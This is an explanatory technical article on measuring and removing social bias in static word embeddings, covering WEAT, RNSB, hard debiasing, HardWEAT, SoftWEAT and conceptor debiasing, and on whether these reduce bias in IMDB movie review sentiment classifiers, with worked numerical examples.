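# Whether reducing bias in word embeddings reduces bias in movie review sentiment analysis

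## Word embeddings in movie review classifiers

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs that sort or label text take these vectors as input. One common use is sentiment analysis of movie reviews, where a classifier labels each review as positive or negative. The vectors are learned from large collections of text, so they carry social associations from that text as well as the ordinary meanings of words. Several research groups have therefore proposed debiasing methods, which change an embedding or its source text to weaken associations between social groups and other words.

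Debiasing word embeddings does not necessarily make a movie review classifier fairer. Debiasing changes the word vectors, but people are affected by the classifier's predictions, which also depend on its own weights. Those weights may give little importance to the associations that a debiasing method removes and much more to ones that it leaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that research on debiasing embeddings relies on the hypothesis that bias in applications will fall too, and that they knew of no earlier work confirming it. They also cite a survey in which a third of all papers on bias in language processing dealt with embeddings, so much of the field's research depends on whether the hypothesis is true.

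### Static word embeddings

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The best-known examples are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, used ready-made versions of all three, with 300 numbers per word and vocabularies of 2 to 3 million words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the textbook example of "bank", whose single vector blends two meanings, the place that holds money and the side of a river. First names such as Rose or Mark also share a vector with the ordinary word if the embedding ignores capital letters.

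*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) describes the usual way of learning such vectors. Each word's vector starts as random numbers. A program then moves through the text, predicting a word from its neighbours, for instance "on" from "the", "cat" and "sat". After each prediction it adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right word more probable. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. GloVe achieves a comparable result by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together and then fitting the vectors to the counts. The version in *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) counts pairs that occur within ten words of each other.

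The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vector for "powerful" is close to the one for "strong" and far from the one for "Paris".

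Words are close together in an embedding space when they appear in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in word2vec was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. A sentiment classifier still has to separate them, which it does by finding a direction in the space along which they differ. That direction need not be closely related to their overall cosine similarity.

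Word embeddings pick up group associations through the same training process as everything else. Bryson (2016) argued that if the meaning of a word is how people use it, then prejudice in usage becomes part of the meaning that a program extracts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In an embedding trained on ordinary web text, they reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, also found an association between "receptionist" and "female" in vectors trained on Google News articles. Any word that signals a social group (a "group word" below) can pick up such associations, whether it is a name typical of the group, a pronoun or a label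 like "christianity".

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, describe how static embeddings were rapidly superseded by models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. But static embeddings are still used. Carlson and colleagues list low-resource settings, computationally efficient models and work on interpretability as present uses, and they trained new GloVe vectors because the 2014 set had no entry for words like "covid". Developers also still build new static systems, such as *StaRSE* (2026), a compact encoder for Russian sentences.

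### The IMDB dataset

Most of the evidence on movie reviews comes from one collection, the Large Movie Review Dataset, which Maas, Daly and colleagues introduced in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). It is also called the IMDB dataset, after the website that supplied the reviews. It contains 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and another 50,000 without labels.

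The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 counts as negative and one with 7 or more as positive. The labelled part excludes reviews with 5 or 6 stars. No film has more than 30 reviews, and the training and test halves cover different films, so a classifier gains little from memorising titles or character names.

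Two features of the collection matter for bias. It contains no lukewarm reviews, so a classifier trained on it has not learned from any, though a developer could still apply the classifier to them. The reviews are also long, averaging 241 tokens (words and punctuation marks), as *Dependency Sensitive Convolutional Neural Networks for Modeling Sentences and Documents* (2016) reports, with a maximum of 2,526 words. Length matters because the effect of a single name on a prediction depends partly on how much other text surrounds it.

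### From a review to a probability

Take the five-word review "Anna gives a wonderful performance", and an invented embedding with two numbers per word instead of 300. The program looks up each word:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Anna | (0.2, 0.2) |
| gives | (0.0, 0.3) |
| a | (0.0, 0.1) |
| wonderful | (1.5, 0.1) |
| performance | (0.3, 0.3) |

The classifier takes one input of fixed size, so the program averages the five vectors and gets (0.4, 0.2). Suppose training on labelled reviews produced the weights (3, −1). The score is then 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into the predicted probability that the review is positive, here 0.73.

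If we replace "Anna" with "Tom", whose vector is (0.7, 0.2), the average becomes (0.5, 0.2), the score 1.3 and the probability 0.79. The probability has risen by almost six percentage points, although the opinion of the film is the same.

For this design one can write down exactly where the change comes from. If w stands for the weights and n for the number of words, the score changes by

w · (v_Tom − v_Anna) / n

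Swapping the names changes the prediction only through the part of their difference that lies along w. A debiasing method could therefore make the two names more similar in every other direction without changing this prediction, or remove a small difference along w and change it a lot. The effect of the swap also shrinks as reviews get longer, and in a review of 241 words it would change the probability by less than 0.002. Group words have the most influence on reviews the classifier is unsure about, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Raising the score from 1.0 to 1.3 adds more than five percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 4.0 to 4.3 adds about half a point.

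### Four designs

The simplest design, used in the example, averages a review's word embeddings and feeds the average to a linear classifier. Averaging discards word order, which Le and Mikolov count as a weakness, but *SwiftEmbed* (2025) cites earlier work in which plain averages classified text surprisingly well. Packer, Halpern and colleagues at Google built a similar movie review analyser in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (2018). They used a pretrained embedding to turn the text of each review into low-dimensional vectors and trained a linear classifier on those vectors.

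Popović and colleagues instead flattened the word vectors, placing them end to end, and put a sigmoid output directly on top. They trained only on texts of at most 50 words. With 300 numbers per word, that makes up to 15,000 inputs, each with its own weight. The model therefore takes word order into account, since any word, including a group word, is given different weights in third place than in tenth. Exchanging one name for another shifts the score of every review in the same direction in the averaged design, but in the flattened design the direction can depend on where the name appears. The flattened design also doesn't divide by the length of the review, which would dampen the effect. It can therefore produce large and inconsistent shifts more easily, even with the same embedding.

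An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the word vectors one after another and updates an internal state at each step. It computes its output from the last state or some combination of the states. A name's effect on the prediction therefore depends on the words around it and can't be expressed in a short formula. LSTMs also tend to lose information over long texts. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) identifies the IMDB dataset as a case where this is a problem, and adds an average of the word vectors to the network to address it.

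The last design uses document vectors. In Le and Mikolov's method, each review has its own vector, which helps predict the review's words and so learns to summarise what the immediate context leaves out. For a new review, the program holds the word vectors fixed and fits only the new document vector. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) initialised such a model with debiased word vectors. They then trained a support vector machine, which finds the widest-margin boundary between two classes, on the document vectors of 40,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on the other 10,000. The word embedding therefore influences the outcome only indirectly. They reported the error rate, which measures whether debiased vectors remain useful for the task but not how the classifier treats different groups.

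### Frozen and trainable embeddings

A developer also has to choose between a frozen embedding, which stays fixed while the classifier is trained, and a trainable one, which changes along with the classifier. Kim calls frozen embeddings "static". In the sense used above, "static" means that each word has a single vector in all contexts, which is also true of a trainable word2vec table.

On 10,662 one-sentence movie reviews, Kim's network reached 76.1% accuracy when it started from random word vectors and trained them, 81.0% with frozen word2vec vectors, and 81.5% with trainable word2vec vectors. Freezing the word2vec vectors thus lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, which makes it a realistic choice for a working system. Training did change the vectors, though. In a variant trained on a second set of movie review sentences, the nearest neighbour of "bad" changed from "good" to "terrible".

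Whether the word vectors are frozen or trainable matters a great deal for debiasing. Frozen vectors reach the classifier exactly as the debiasing method left them, but trainable vectors may change during training, and a group word that occurs often in negative reviews can acquire a negative slant after debiasing. Popović and colleagues prevented this both by freezing the embedding and by training only on texts without any of the group words under study. If a group word then shifts a prediction, the shift must come from its pretrained vector, combined with weights that the classifier learned from other words.

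Even when the embeddings are frozen, a classifier trained on debiased vectors has new weights. Comparing classifiers from before and after debiasing therefore mixes the effect of debiasing with the ordinary variation between training runs, so a single pair of classifiers is weak evidence.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in the predictions

Embedding bias, often called intrinsic bias, is bias in the word vectors themselves. The most common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close the words for two groups are to two other sets of words. Application bias, or extrinsic bias, is bias in the output of a system that uses the embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

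The natural test in sentiment analysis is to change only the group word in a review and compare the two predictions. Let d be the predicted probability of a positive label with one group word minus the probability with the other. The prediction gap is the average of d over many reviews. The prediction spread is how much d varies across reviews, words from the same group, or retrained classifiers. The variance of d is one measure of this spread.

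Either the gap or the spread can be zero when the other is not. If d is +0.2 for half of the reviews and −0.2 for the other half, the gap is zero although every prediction has moved by 20 percentage points. If d is 0.05 for every review, the gap is 0.05 and the spread is zero. Jentzsch and Turan had the same difficulty with BERT and reported both a total bias (the mean of d, which is a prediction gap) and an absolute bias (the mean size of d, ignoring its sign). Absolute bias would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. It detects shifts that cancel out in the average, but it also rises when all predictions shift together, so it does not measure spread alone.

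How much these biases matter depends on how the predictions are used. Packer and colleagues imagine a developer who uses a biased analyser to pick a few films to watch. This would do little harm, since the films at the top of the list are probably well liked anyway. They then imagine the same developer hiring and paying actors according to the average score the analyser gives their reviews. A gap in scores between groups would then systematically lower one group's pay, even if it were too small to turn any positive label negative. Spread in scores without a gap between groups would leave the group averages equal, but individual actors would still gain or lose money because of their names.

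## How bias in an embedding is measured

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers from January 2020 onwards that used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or its sentence-level version. Caliskan and colleagues modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people pair two concepts they find similar than two they find different. WEAT uses the cosine similarity of word vectors in place of reaction time.

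### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT needs four lists of words. The two target sets, X and Y, have the same size and might hold names typical of European Americans and of African Americans. The two attribute sets, A and B, might hold pleasant words such as "freedom" and unpleasant ones such as "abuse". The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

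A positive value means that w is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up the associations in each group and takes the difference:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a difference would be by chance. It pools all the target words, splits them in half in every possible way, and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original grouping. Long lists have too many possible splits to test them all, so Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and took the p-value from the curve, according to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

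The effect size d expresses the difference between the groups in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Five of them are shown here beside the effect sizes that psychologists had found in people:

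| Target sets | Attribute sets | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" warns against directly comparing its results from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) with those from the Implicit Association Test, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and not people. Group words can also serve as the attributes in a WEAT, as in the test that measures whether mathematics and arts words are associated with male or female words.

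### What the effect size leaves out

Suppose a test on four names gives these invented associations with pleasant words:

| Name | Association | Association after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Anne | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Aisha | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Keisha | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The group means are 0.15 and −0.05, so they differ by 0.20. The sample standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.129, and d is 0.20 / 0.129, or about 1.55. (The population standard deviation, which some papers use, would give 1.79. With 64 names the two versions differ by less than 1%.)

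After halving, the means differ by only 0.10, but the standard deviation has also halved, to about 0.065, so the effect size is still 1.55. The p-value doesn't change either, because every split keeps its place in the ranking.

A classifier's prediction gap, in contrast, depends on the size of the associations. Caliskan and colleagues illustrate this in a draft of their paper with a deliberately crude movie review analyser, which scores each word by its association with positive and negative words and adds up the scores. If this analyser used the associations in the table, replacing one of the last two names with one of the first two would raise a review's score by 0.20 on average. Halving the associations would reduce the average rise to 0.10, so debiasing would have removed half of the gap without lowering d.

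The value of d can also fall while the gap between the groups stays the same. If the associations were 0.35 and −0.05 for the first group and 0.15 and −0.25 for the second, the means would still differ by 0.20, and so would the analyser's average scores. But d would halve to 0.77, because the names within each group now differ more from one another. The effect of a single swap would range from −0.20 to +0.60, instead of from 0.10 to 0.30. Popović and colleagues use d, averaged over several tests, as their bias level, so a drop in that level could mean a smaller gap between the groups or a larger spread within them.

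The effect size also compares the two groups only with each other. In the test on young and old people's names, d was 1.21, which suggests that the embedding links old people's names with unpleasant words. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) looked at the underlying cosines and found that both groups of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

The formula also differs between papers. Caliskan and colleagues average the cosines, while Popović and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues print a maximum in place of each mean. With a maximum, a name's association depends only on the closest pleasant word and the closest unpleasant word. For example, a name might have cosines of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four pleasant words and 0.2 to each of four unpleasant words. Its association is −0.05 with means and +0.10 with maxima. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues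 describe the measure in words as a difference in mean cosine similarity, so the maximum in their formula may be a misprint.

### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, argued that distances between vectors say little about whether an embedding will lead to discrimination in use. Their measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), uses the predictions of a small classifier instead:

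1. Train a logistic regression on a list of positive and negative words, using their vectors from the embedding under study. The model learns weights w, and σ(w · v) is its predicted probability that a word with vector v is negative, where σ is the sigmoid function.
2. Apply the model to t group words, such as the names of religions, to get a negative probability for each.
3. Divide each probability by the sum of all of them. The resulting shares p₁ to p_t add up to 1.
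4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these shares and a uniform distribution in which every group word has the share 1/t:

RNSB = sum of pᵢ × ln(t × pᵢ) over all t group words

RNSB is 0 if the model rates all group words as equally negative. If three group words have negative probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and RNSB is about 0.20.

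RNSB is closer to sentiment analysis than WEAT is. WEAT compares names along a direction set by the average pleasant and average unpleasant word vectors. RNSB uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate positive from negative words, and a linear movie review classifier learns in the same way. The difference matters because words of opposite sentiment can have similar vectors, as "good" and "bad" do in word2vec. RNSB also takes account of vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. However, RNSB learns its weights from isolated words, and weights learned from reviews may differ.

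Sweeney and Najafian compared GloVe, word2vec and ConceptNet, an embedding that combines several sources. They trained on an established sentiment word list and assumed that its labels were unbiased, which would mean that any difference between groups came from the embedding. Their group words were the most frequent nationality and religion terms in Wikipedia.

| Group words | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
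|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

They describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than word2vec's and GloVe's. This is true for national origin, but for religion its score is only about 3.5 times lower than word2vec's. They also found that in GloVe the negative predictions for Indian, Mexican and Russian identities were highly correlated, and concluded that a classifier might treat these groups unfairly in similar ways.

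RNSB shares a limitation with d, since dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the probabilities. Negative probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 also give an RNSB of 0.20, although the largest difference between groups is now 5 percentage points instead of 75. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out another problem. The divergence has no sign, so an embedding that debiasing has pushed too far, into the opposite bias, looks the same as one that still has its original bias. For two groups they use a signed version:

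(f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ + f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the average negative probabilities of the two groups. If f₁ is 0.3 and f₂ is 0.5, the result is 0.25, and if debiasing swapped the two values, it would be −0.25.

### Word lists and statistical confidence

The outcome of a WEAT depends on which words stand for a group or a quality. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed this with one word in each list. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both effect sizes were 2.0, the maximum. Any two target words whose associations differ at all produce this result, because the effect size divides the difference by the population standard deviation, which for two words is exactly half the difference. For "dog" and "cat", a difference of 0.001 was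 enough.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe these results as highly significant, with p-values of 0. But two target words can be split into two groups in only two ways, and the p-value is 0 only because the original definition doesn't count ties. May and colleagues do count ties, which would make the p-value 0.5. The one-word case exaggerates the problem, since Caliskan and colleagues used between 6 and 32 target words per group. But it shows that the effect size depends little on the size of the underlying difference, which is also true of longer lists.

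The pleasantness tests use long word lists, so each name's association is an average over as many as 50 cosines, but the significance test treats that average as a single exact observation. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated unbiased data and found that such methods could easily give results similar to the published ones. They also criticise the lack of control words, because names and religious terms may be closer to any word about people than to words for objects, even without a stereotype. When they added neutral words and modelled the individual cosines, the uncertainty intervals were fairly wide, and the stereotyped words differed only modestly from neutral words about people. A small drop in a WEAT score after debiasing is therefore weak evidence that the embedding has changed as intended.

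### Word frequency

Cosine similarity also depends on how common the words are, because the squared length of a word's vector grows roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word such as "door" unbiased if it has the same inner product with "male" as with "female". Computing the cosines involves dividing these inner products by the lengths of the vectors for "male" and "female". If those two words are not equally frequent, the cosines differ and "door" appears to have a gender.

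They add that this often goes unnoticed in gender tests, because pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but that lists of pleasant and unpleasant words have no such pairing. Even gender pairs may not be balanced. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". They then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which keeps each word's frequency but removes any real associations between words. In new embeddings trained on the shuffled text, frequent words still had a male bias in both GloVe and word2vec, and rare words had a female bias in GloVe.

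They expect the same distortion for other kinds of bias if the attribute lists differ in word frequency. Race tests may well be affected. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names that were too rare in their corpus, then dropped the same number of European American names at random, which made the lists equally long but did not match the names by frequency. If the vectors encode how common a name is, a movie review classifier could respond to that too, so the effect is not purely a measurement error.

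Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the differences between the vectors of paired words, such as "man" and "woman", and finds their main shared direction, b. The bias of a word with vector w is then w · b, without dividing by the length of w. A linear classifier also takes the dot product of a vector with a direction, but it learns that direction from reviews rather than from chosen word pairs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that every measure of this type is sensitive to its word lists.

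### The shape of the embedding

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread evenly in all directions. In real embeddings, some directions vary much more than others and dominate the cosines. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this with whitening, a transformation that gives every direction the same variance. They repeated the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, two of them static embeddings. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 became significant.

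Whitening changed the results of the tests on racial names most. For the longest name lists, d in GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant, though the two tests with shorter lists remained significant. The link between male names and careers hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.63. It isn't obvious whether the numbers from before or after whitening are better. Whitening brought GloVe's cosines closer to human judgements of similarity on all three benchmarks, two of word pairs and one of sentence pairs, but for word2vec it improved the match on one and slightly worsened it on two.

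Whitening is also reversible, so a linear classifier that averages word vectors could make exactly the same predictions from whitened vectors as from the originals if its weights and constant term were adjusted. The effect size for racial names in GloVe can therefore fall by three quarters without changing the predicted sentiment of any movie review.

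## How bias is removed from an embedding

Most debiasing methods change some of the vectors in a finished embedding without retraining it. Researchers can also change the training text and learn new vectors from it, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did by randomly swapping gendered words and names. Four methods that edit finished vectors matter most for movie reviews: hard debiasing, which many later methods build on, and HardWEAT, SoftWEAT and Conceptor debiasing, which Popović and colleagues tested on IMDB reviews.

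### Hard debiasing

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* introduced hard debiasing to remove gender stereotypes while keeping links that are true by definition, such as the one between "queen" and "female". The method scales all vectors to length 1 and then identifies a gender direction. The difference between "she" and "he" is a natural candidate, but single pairs are unreliable because some words have uses unrelated to gender. For example, "man" also occurs in phrases like "oh man", and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

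Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues combine ten pairs of gendered words, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. For each pair, they subtract the average of the two word vectors from both, which leaves two opposite vectors. The gender direction g is the direction along which the resulting twenty vectors vary most, their first principal component.

According to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python toolkit that includes the method, the paper describes taking principal components of the ten differences, but the original code centres each pair. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. Subtracting the average difference would remove what the ten pairs have in common, which is the gender direction.

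A single direction accounted for about 60% of the variation among the pairs in the original study. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that it accounted for only a little over 40% in their own embeddings, so they also tested a version with two directions.

The next step, neutralising, removes the component along g from a word and restores its length:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0) and a neutral word has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting its component along g leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (0, 1). The vector now has no component along g, but the rest of it has grown by a quarter. Real changes are usually much smaller. For 327 occupation words in word2vec, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08. At that value, the rest of the vector grows by about 0.3%.

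Hard debiasing neutralises every word that is not on a list of gender-specific words. The list starts with 218 words chosen using dictionary definitions, and a linear classifier extends it to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in word2vec. The list that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words. They had web search in mind and treated doubtful words as neutral, but they advise adapting the list to the application. This would be worth doing for film reviews, because the 218 words include "actress" and "heroine" but not "actor" or "hero", so debiasing removes the gender component from the male terms but not the female ones.

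Neutralising isn't enough to put a word at the same distance from both members of a pair, because the pair may also differ in other directions. "Babysit", for example, is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The last step, equalising, gives both words the same vector apart from g and places them symmetrically on either side:

e′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Here ν is the average of the pair without its component along g. Suppose the first coordinate is the component along g, with positive values meaning female, and that "grandmother" is (0, 1), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8) and the neutralised "babysit" is (0, 1). The inner product of "babysit" is 1.0 with "grandmother" and 0.8 with "grandfather". The pair's average is (−0.3, 0.9), so ν is (0, 0.9), and the new vectors are (0.44, 0.9) for "grandmother" and (−0.44, 0.9) for "grandfather". Both have an inner product of 0.9 with "babysit".

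Equalising increased the distance between "grandmother" and "grandfather" from 0.63 to 0.87. It never brings two vectors of length 1 closer together. It makes them differ only along the gender direction g, and moves them further apart if their average leaned towards one gender.

Only 52 pairs go through this step, and names need separate treatment. Hall Maudslay and colleagues added 5,000 first names and paired each with a name of the other gender. In their embedding of news text, the WEAT effect size for names and careers was 1.74 before debiasing and 1.15 after the two-direction version of hard debiasing. Adding the names lowered it further, to 0.59.

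In the original study, crowd workers rated 150 analogies the embedding produced of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after debiasing. A softer variant tested in the same study removed less bias. It multiplies all vectors by one matrix, chosen to weaken the link between neutral words and g while preserving the inner products between words.

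*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) proposed a simpler procedure, which removes the component along g from every word, including "he" and "she". This makes "he" and "she" almost identical, while "man" and "woman" end up close but distinct because "man" has additional senses. The procedure removes only one dimension out of 300, and the paper reports that it reduces bias more than hard debiasing does. The paper also computed a gender direction from ten common male and ten common female names, which had a cosine of 0.81 with the direction from word pairs. The two directions therefore capture much of the same gender information, but not all of it.

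### HardWEAT

Hard debiasing was designed for two groups. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) extended it to more than two, as with race and religion, by replacing pairs of words with sets of equivalent words. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) used eleven such sets for religion, one of which could be "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".

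Popović and colleagues wanted to treat gender, race and religion together. Their HardWEAT method has five steps:

1. For each kind of bias c, compute a direction def_c from its group words, in the same way as the gender direction.
2. Average the WEAT effect sizes for that kind of bias to get its bias level, δ_c.
3. Combine the directions into a weighted centroid, Ω = Σ δ_c def_c / Σ δ_c.
4. Neutralise all words outside the lists of group words, so that they are perpendicular to Ω.
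5. Place the group words at equal intervals on circles.

Popović and colleagues compute the effect sizes with means in the published version, so the maximum in the preprint was probably a misprint. In GloVe, the bias levels were 0.62 for gender, 0.71 for race and 0.77 for religion, so the three directions have similar weights, between 29% and 37%.

Because the directions are combined, neutralising removes only one direction in total, not one for each kind of bias. Suppose there are two kinds with equal bias levels, gender with direction (1, 0) and race with direction (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Neutralising moves a word at (1, 0), which has a gender association but no racial one, to (0.5, −0.5) before normalisation. The word loses half of its gender association and acquires a racial one. Reversing one of the two directions would also change the centroid. A principal component can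 point either way, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing its sign. Popović and colleagues warn that results can be poor when there are many kinds of bias with similar levels and very different directions, and they let the user choose another centroid.

For the group words, HardWEAT first computes a centre o for each kind of bias by removing the component along Ω from def_c. It then spaces the centres of the n groups evenly on a small circle around o:

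eᵢ = o + r cos(2πi/n) v₁ + r sin(2πi/n) v₂

The vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular to o. The same formula then spaces the words of each group around the group's centre, on a circle with a much larger radius. It would place four words at 90°, 180°, 270° and 360°, in list order. Their old vectors don't affect which word goes where, so "church" could end up in a place that has nothing to do with churches. The program chooses the radii at random. If a neutral word is too close to a relocated group word (within 45° by default), the program changes the larger radius and tries again.

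This arrangement almost guarantees a low WEAT score. The group averages differ by at most the diameter of the small circle, while the words within each group are spread around the large one, so the effect size is close to zero whenever the large circle's radius is much greater than the small one's. Popović and colleagues report bias levels of 0.0 throughout. But an individual group word can still be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and a reviewer who uses that word is affected by its position rather than the group average.

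### SoftWEAT

The same researchers designed SoftWEAT to reduce bias without destroying the meaning of the group words. It moves all the words in a group by the same amount in the same direction, instead of repositioning each word separately.

By default the method only acts on associations with an average effect size above 0.6 or below −0.6. Suppose male names are too close to words about careers and science. SoftWEAT takes the first principal component of each of these two word sets and makes them the rows of a matrix A. It then looks for a vector n that is perpendicular to both, so that An = 0. In 300 dimensions many vectors meet this condition, and the method selects a candidate that lowers the average WEAT effect size the most. If m is the average vector of the group, every word in the group moves by

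ψ = λ(n − m)

The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the words stay where they are, and at 1 the group's average moves to n.

In a small example, pleasant words lie along (1, 0), n = (0, 1), and two group words are at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The average of the group words is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.5 the translation is (−0.25, 0.25), which moves the words to (0.35, 0.65) and (0.15, 0.85). With λ = 1 they move to (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, 1.1). Their average is then (0, 1), which has no pleasant component, but the pleasant components of the two words still differ by 0.2, as they did before the translation.

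The same is true of any group, because adding the same vector to all of its word vectors does not change the differences between them. So if a classifier averages word vectors and its weights stay the same, SoftWEAT can change the average effect of replacing one group's names with another's, but not how much the effect varies from name to name.

SoftWEAT also moves the neighbours of the group words. By default, these are the 20 words closest to each group word, counting only words that occur at least 200 times in the English Wikipedia. Moving them keeps a name in the list of group words close to similar names that are not in it. SoftWEAT leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchanged.

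More debiasing isn't always better. Moving male words away from science may create a new bias by bringing them closer to "aggressive". When Schlender and Spanakis varied λ for religious bias, the WEAT score fell until λ reached 0.6 and then rose again.

The last, optional step scales the vectors to length 1. This can have a considerable effect of its own, since longer vectors have more influence in a classifier that adds or averages them. If a group word's vector has length 5, normalising it cuts its contribution to a fifth. Schlender and Spanakis found that the RNSB score was already good at λ = 0, where the translation does nothing, and attributed this to normalising the religious words and their neighbours. Popović and colleagues describe normalising all vectors, which would not weaken the group words relative to the others in the same way. A comparison with the original embedding therefore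 needs a control that is normalised but not translated. Otherwise, an effect of vector length may be mistaken for an effect of the translation.

### Conceptor debiasing

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions and weakens others. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) defines it as a positive semidefinite matrix whose singular values, the factors by which it scales different directions, lie between 0 and 1. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) used conceptors to improve embeddings by weakening the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, which partly encode word frequency. For debiasing, *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (Karve, Ungar and Sedoc, 2019) computed the conceptor from group words only.

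Let the columns of Z be the vectors of k group words, and let R = ZZᵀ/k. The conceptor is

C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. C approximately reproduces the group words, so I − C suppresses what they consist of. The method multiplies every vector in the vocabulary by I − C. Along a principal direction of R in which the group words have an average squared component σ, this leaves a fraction α⁻² / (σ + α⁻²) of the original value.

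The parameter α, called the aperture, controls the strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and as α grows towards infinity all vectors shrink towards zero. Popović and colleagues used α = 2 in their movie review test, while Schlender and Spanakis used α = 10, which is far more aggressive:

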